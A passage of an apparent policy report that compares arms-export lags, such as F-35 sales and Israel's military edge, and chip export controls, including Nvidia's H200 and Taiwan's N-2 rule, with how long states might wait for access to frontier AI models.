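Israel can also receive compensation when the United States arms a neighbour, which preserves Israel's lead without blocking the sale and lets American companies sell to both countries. In 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel seeks 'compensation' from US for Saudi F-35 deal* reported that Israel would seek new American weapons in return for the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia, although its military would have preferred that no other country in the region get them. Kikar HaShabbat's *ישראל דורשת פיצוי* lists bunker-busting bombs, autonomous strike systems and advanced satellite systems among the likely requests, and says that the United States had so far refused to supply them in full.

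Compensation works only if the protected state can pay for it. In November 2026, Trump said he would end direct military aid to Israel by the end of the year. Israel then had about $10 billion of American weapons on order that existing aid commitments did not cover, including 25 more F-35s, according to World Israel News' *Israel faces $10 billion arms bill* (2026).

### The F-35 disputes

Israel has been the only country in the Middle East to fly the F-35, a stealth fighter that is hard for radar to detect. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the first to challenge that position. On 10 November 2020, weeks after the UAE established relations with Israel, the State Department approved the sale of 50 F-35s to it for $10.4 billion. Defense Daily's *Three Senators Introduce Resolutions to Block UAE Arms Sales* reports that the jets were part of a package worth up to $23 billion.

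Israel had dropped its objections in October, after the Pentagon promised to preserve its military edge. The senators failed to block the sale, but the UAE did not get the aircraft. The Biden administration reviewed the deal and worried about Chinese technology in Emirati networks. In December 2021, the UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France, then suspended its talks with the United States, citing cost and American restrictions on how it could use the aircraft. The American conditions had made the better aircraft less attractive than one the UAE could control more freely.

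Trump said in November 2025 that he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia. On 17 September 2026, the State Department approved the sale of 48 for $24.3 billion, as Ynet's *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports. Israel wanted the sale to go ahead only if Saudi Arabia established relations with it, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Proposed U.S. $24.3 billion sale of F-35 fighter jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Senator Rand Paul introduced a resolution to block the sale, but it was still in committee when Congress's review period ended on 17 October. The two governments could then sign an agreement, though Saudi Arabia was unlikely to get its first aircraft before 2030 to 2032.

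Saudi Arabia's F-35s would still differ from Israel's in several ways. The Aviationist's *Trump Says F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia Has Been Approved* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Saudi version would be less sophisticated than Israel's. Israel has fitted its F-35s with its own electronic warfare systems and can integrate its own weapons. Kikar HaShabbat expects the Saudis to have no right to modify theirs and to face limits on software and some weapons. Israel expects to have at least 75 F-35s. It received its first in December 2016, so a Saudi delivery in 2030 to 2032 would come about 14 to 16 years later.

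American intelligence agencies also worry that China could learn the F-35's secrets through its ties with Saudi Arabia. One proposed safeguard would admit only American and Saudi citizens to the bases that house the jets. Exporting a weaker version would limit what China could learn from a leak but would not prevent one.

Israel also objects to the sale of F-35s to Turkey. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russia's S-400 air-defence system, which might have collected information about the aircraft. In early December 2026, Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s in order to buy F-35s. Jewish Insider's *Trump says Turkey has agreed to give up Russian missile-defense systems* (2026) reports that before any sale, the administration must certify that the S-400s are gone and that Turkey will not buy them again. Meeting the American security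 concerns would not remove Israel's objection, because Israel fears what Turkey could do with the aircraft.

An AI supplier could have the same two kinds of obligation. Suppose the United States promised an ally new models within two months and a four-month lead over a neighbouring state. The neighbour would have to wait six months, even if it had excellent security and the United States had no reason of its own to delay. Concessions to the United States alone would not shorten the wait. A recipient should therefore ask a supplier to disclose any promise to keep another state ahead, and to agree that no such promise can lengthen the recipient's own lag.

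### Owned weapons and hosted models

A 14-year lead with the F-35 is possible because fighters age slowly. An air force can upgrade an aircraft's radar and missiles and keep flying it for 40 years. AI models become outdated much faster, so arms exports are no guide to how many months an AI lag should last.

Weapons exports are more useful for comparing how much control a supplier keeps. Iran used scavenged and home-made parts to keep its American F-14s flying for decades after the 1979 revolution ended American support. An F-35 buyer is more dependent because, as Defence Security Asia's *Trump Approves F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia* points out, it also buys into an American system of maintenance, training and software. The user of a hosted AI model depends on its supplier even more than an F-35 buyer does.

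| What the recipient has | How the supplier could stop it working | Whether the supplier can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Tank or older fighter | By withholding parts, over months or years | No |
| F-35 | By withholding parts and software support | Partly, through updates |
| Downloaded model weights | It could not, if the recipient has its own chips | No |
| Hosted model | By cutting access, within hours | Yes, at any time |

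An AI supplier that hosts its model can cut off a recipient that becomes hostile, which removes one of the main reasons for giving friendly recipients a weaker version. *The story of the F-20 Tigershark (including pilot interview)* (Hush-Kit, 2023) quotes Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's advanced aircraft division, as writing that Northrop's export fighter was meant to be "vulnerable to our own state-of-the-art interceptors" in case a friendly buyer became an enemy. Rich worked for a competitor, and official policy described the F-X as a defence against other countries' air attacks. Still, an exporter that cannot recall a fighter has an obvious reason to keep it beatable. An AI supplier that hands over its model's weights has the same reason to provide a weaker version, because it cannot take them back.

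The same control makes the recipient's position worse. A buyer can cut a piece from a tank's armour, test it and rely on the result for as long as it owns the tank. A hosted model costs far less to test, but the supplier could replace it soon after the test. The recipient would have to keep testing, without warning and from accounts the supplier could not recognise, for as long as the agreement lasted.

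## Chip rules that keep buyers a generation behind

Computers become outdated faster than fighter jets, so governments that restrict computer exports have had to decide how far behind a buyer should stay and how often to move the limit. The United States and Taiwan have both written such lags into their rules and revised them several times.

### Supercomputer limits that ordinary machines overtook

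In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

In 1999, the Commerce Department's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* raised the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. In August 2000, President Clinton announced a limit of 28,000 for countries like Russia and China, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Five months later the limit was 85,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gives "rapid technological advances" as the reason. In January 2002, President Bush raised the limit again, to 190,000. It had grown more than fifteenfold in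 about two and a half years, doubling every seven or eight months on average.

Officials had little choice but to change the export limit on computer performance. By 1999 it covered a desktop computer, the new Power Mac G4, which Apple advertised by showing it surrounded by tanks. The limit also applied to each machine separately, so it did little to stop a buyer from linking many smaller ones.

Even frequent revisions came late. Part of the 1999 increase took effect only about 180 days after the president reported to Congress. At the pace of those years, the limit would have needed to rise by about another 70 percent during that wait.

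GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the increase in the computer export threshold to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The administration had justified the increase mainly by how widely available such computers were. Wide availability is a good reason to drop a control that no longer works, but it doesn't show what a buyer could do with a faster computer.

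The unit of measurement also became obsolete. By 2006 the government was measuring computers in "Weighted TeraFlops", according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

### From a couple of generations to the largest possible lead

The United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain technologies. On 16 September 2022, at a technology summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (Boston Global Forum, 2022), President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it should now keep as large a lead as possible, particularly in advanced chips.

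Officials had to keep raising the limit on chip speed under the old aim, but under the new one they could leave it unchanged and let the lead grow. Suppose the limit allows chips half as fast as today's best, and the best chips double in speed every two years. If the limit stays the same, the buyer's chips will be a quarter as fast as the best after two years and an eighth as fast after four.

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its first limits covered chips that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result to China as the H800. A year later the department tightened the rules to stop designers from building chips that fell just below the limits, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia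 then developed the H20 for China, which had much less calculating power but kept plenty of fast memory, so it was better at running finished models than at training new ones.

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the new controls. A few months later the administration allowed the H20 again. A Chinese company planning a data centre during these years could not have known which chip it would be allowed to buy when the building was ready.

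### How far behind the H200 was

On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a much better chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China, Fortune reported. California Insider's *Trump Tells Xi US Will Ship Nvidia H200 Chips to ‘Approved Customers’* quotes him complaining that earlier policy had made American companies spend billions on "'degraded' products that nobody wanted". Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation remained off limits.

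An AFP report in SpaceDaily put the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which supporters could cite as evidence that it was old. Nvidia had been shipping the H200 for about that long, but Blackwell had been selling in volume for only about a year. For the first six of those 18 months, the H200 was as good as anything a customer could easily buy.

Critics compared the chips' speeds rather than their dates. ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* gives figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Blackwell was only about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training models, but five times as fast for running them. Nvidia's own research suggested Blackwell was ten times as fast for some tasks.

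By the institute's figures, a Chinese developer would need 15,000 H200s to match 10,000 Blackwell chips for training, and 50,000 to match them for running models. The extra chips would cost money and use more electricity, but a rich company could afford them. A state with an older AI model can't catch up so easily, because extra attempts may not help a model that lacks the necessary skill.

Restricting buyers to older chips does little without a limit on quantity, because they can compensate by buying more. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and they faced a 25 percent tariff on the way. The Straits Times' *US signed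 off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship.

The administration also seems to have relied on an argument from availability, much like the one GAO criticised in 2002. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), a person familiar with the discussions said Trump saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) puts the H200 at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. Both could be right, since Huawei can build a fast system by joining many slower chips.

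Huawei would still have to make enough chips. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, the company's founder says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. If the transcript is genuine, Huawei's systems were a poor substitute for the H200 because there were too few of them, however well each one performed. Similarly, a free AI model that a recipient could download would be of little use if they had too few chips to run it.

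### Companies that wanted the chip and a government that held it back

By May 2026, the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but Nvidia had not delivered any to them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, about 10,000 chips each. China's economic planning agency had to approve every purchase and wanted companies to keep most of the chips they were allowed to buy in Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was then reportedly holding would need about 625 megawatts, more than all of Hong Kong's data centres can supply.

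By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 17 November it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping.

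Beijing was cautious because it did not want to depend on American technology and was promoting Chinese chips. Officials also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had to pass through the United States before delivery. In July 2025 they had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and state media had called that chip unsafe and outdated.

Chinese companies were much keener on less advanced chips than foreign governments had been on America's export fighters. According to CNA, by the end of October sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that met the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Those orders are hard to reconcile with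 Trump's remark that nobody wanted degraded products. Countries that turned down the export fighters could hope for a standard F-16 instead, whereas no Chinese company could legally import a Blackwell chip.

Beijing appears to have let in the older American chip mainly where Chinese ones fell short. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for running models. DeepSeek had tried repeatedly to train a model on Huawei chips before going back to Nvidia's. The lag imposed by American export rules is not the only reason for China's turn to its own chips. Beijing had been trying to build a domestic industry long before 2022, though repeated changes in American policy gave it little reason to stop.

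Chinese companies could also rent newer Blackwell chips in data centres in Singapore or Malaysia, because the rules governed where a chip was. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that the Institute for Progress forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from such rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips bound for five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Companies could get around the lag in an access guarantee in a similar way, by buying newer models through subsidiaries in a country with a shorter lag.

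### Taiwan's rule for TSMC

Taiwan uses a lag to keep its leading industry at home. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, produces Nvidia's chips. Under what officials call the N-2 rule (*N* is the newest generation in Taiwan), the company may use abroad only technologies two generations behind its most advanced processes at home, according to Taiwan News. TSMC is building several plants in Arizona, so the United States is among those kept behind.

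Taiwan's government has changed its mind about how far overseas chip plants must trail even faster than Washington did about supercomputers. For years it required them to stay at least two generations behind. In January 2025 the economy ministry said TSMC could make its next-generation 2-nanometre chips in the United States. "Those were old-time rules," the minister said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*. By March another minister was promising a one-generation lag, as TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC’s U.S. investment* (2025) reports. Parliament then passed a law that lets officials attach conditions to investments abroad but leaves the size of the lag to be set later, according to heise's *Now official*. Officials have since returned to a two-generation lag.

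These rules have not settled what counts as a generation. Chipmakers name each manufacturing process after a length, such as 3 or 2 nanometres, but the names no longer measure any part of the chip. TSMC also sells variants, and it planned to offer two flagship processes from late 2026, N2P for ordinary products and A16 for power-hungry computing. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* says it was unclear which of the two officials would restrict. TSMC plans to follow both with A14 in 2028. The table shows what N-2 would then allow abroad.

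| Newest process in Taiwan | Allowed abroad if A16 belongs to the 2-nanometre generation | Allowed abroad if A16 is a generation of its own |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | 5-nanometre family | 3-nanometre |
| A14 | 3-nanometre | 2-nanometre |

TSMC's first Arizona plant uses processes from the 5-nanometre family, so it complies whether or not A16 counts as a separate generation. The second plant is due to make 3-nanometre chips in 2027. It can open on time if A16 counts as a separate generation. Otherwise, it has to wait until A14 arrives in Taiwan in 2028. A third plant, planned for 2-nanometre and A16 chips around the end of the decade, could face a longer wait.

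Lin Fa-cheng, the deputy minister who explained the rule, did not settle how to count generations. According to Tom's Hardware, he gave the example that TSMC could make 1.6-nanometre chips abroad once it had a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process at home. If the newest process is 1.4 nanometres, the lag is only one generation, even when A16, the 1.6-nanometre process, is counted separately. The same report puts the lag at two or four years, depending on the count.

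The rule does not seem to have delayed an Arizona plant so far. TSMC has its own reasons to start each new process near its engineers in Taiwan, so it might have made much the same plans without the rule. The rule will face a harder test if American customers want the newest process made in Arizona. In July 2026, after TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, Taiwan's cabinet again promised to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

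### Who counts the generations, and how often

These governments wrote their limits in different ways, and the wording determined what happened when technology improved.

| Rule | How the limit is written | Effect of better technology if nobody revises the rule |
|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer controls | A fixed speed | Ordinary machines need licences |
| US chip limits of 2022 and 2023 | A fixed speed, among other measures | The buyer falls further behind |
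| H200 decision | A named chip | The buyer falls further behind |
| Taiwan's N-2 | Two generations behind the newest | The buyer's limit rises too |

The H200 shows how quickly a chip named in a rule becomes outdated. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy that made it the best Nvidia chip China could buy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. If the chip was 18 months behind when Trump approved it, it was about 29 months behind by then, using the same measure.

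A relative rule like Taiwan's avoids this, but it gives power to whoever counts the generations. In AI that would be the developer, which chooses its models' names. For example, a recipient kept one generation behind Fable 5.2 would have Fable 5.1 if each decimal release counts as a generation, but Opus 4.8 if only whole-number releases count. A guarantee would need to define a generation by measured performance, or set the lag in months instead.

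Taiwan's officials review their list of controlled technologies once a year. That may suit factories that take years to build, but the leading AI model would change several times between annual reviews. The US government once changed its supercomputer limit after five months and still had to more than double it a year later. If both sides agreed on a formula in advance, they wouldn't have to negotiate each change, as long as they also agreed on who supplies the numbers.

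China's response is a less direct guide to what recipients would do, because China bought chips partly to train its own frontier models, and a state with an access guarantee would have promised not to train any. A recipient could still ration its use of the supplied model, as Beijing rationed the H200, and use open-weight models for the rest of its work.
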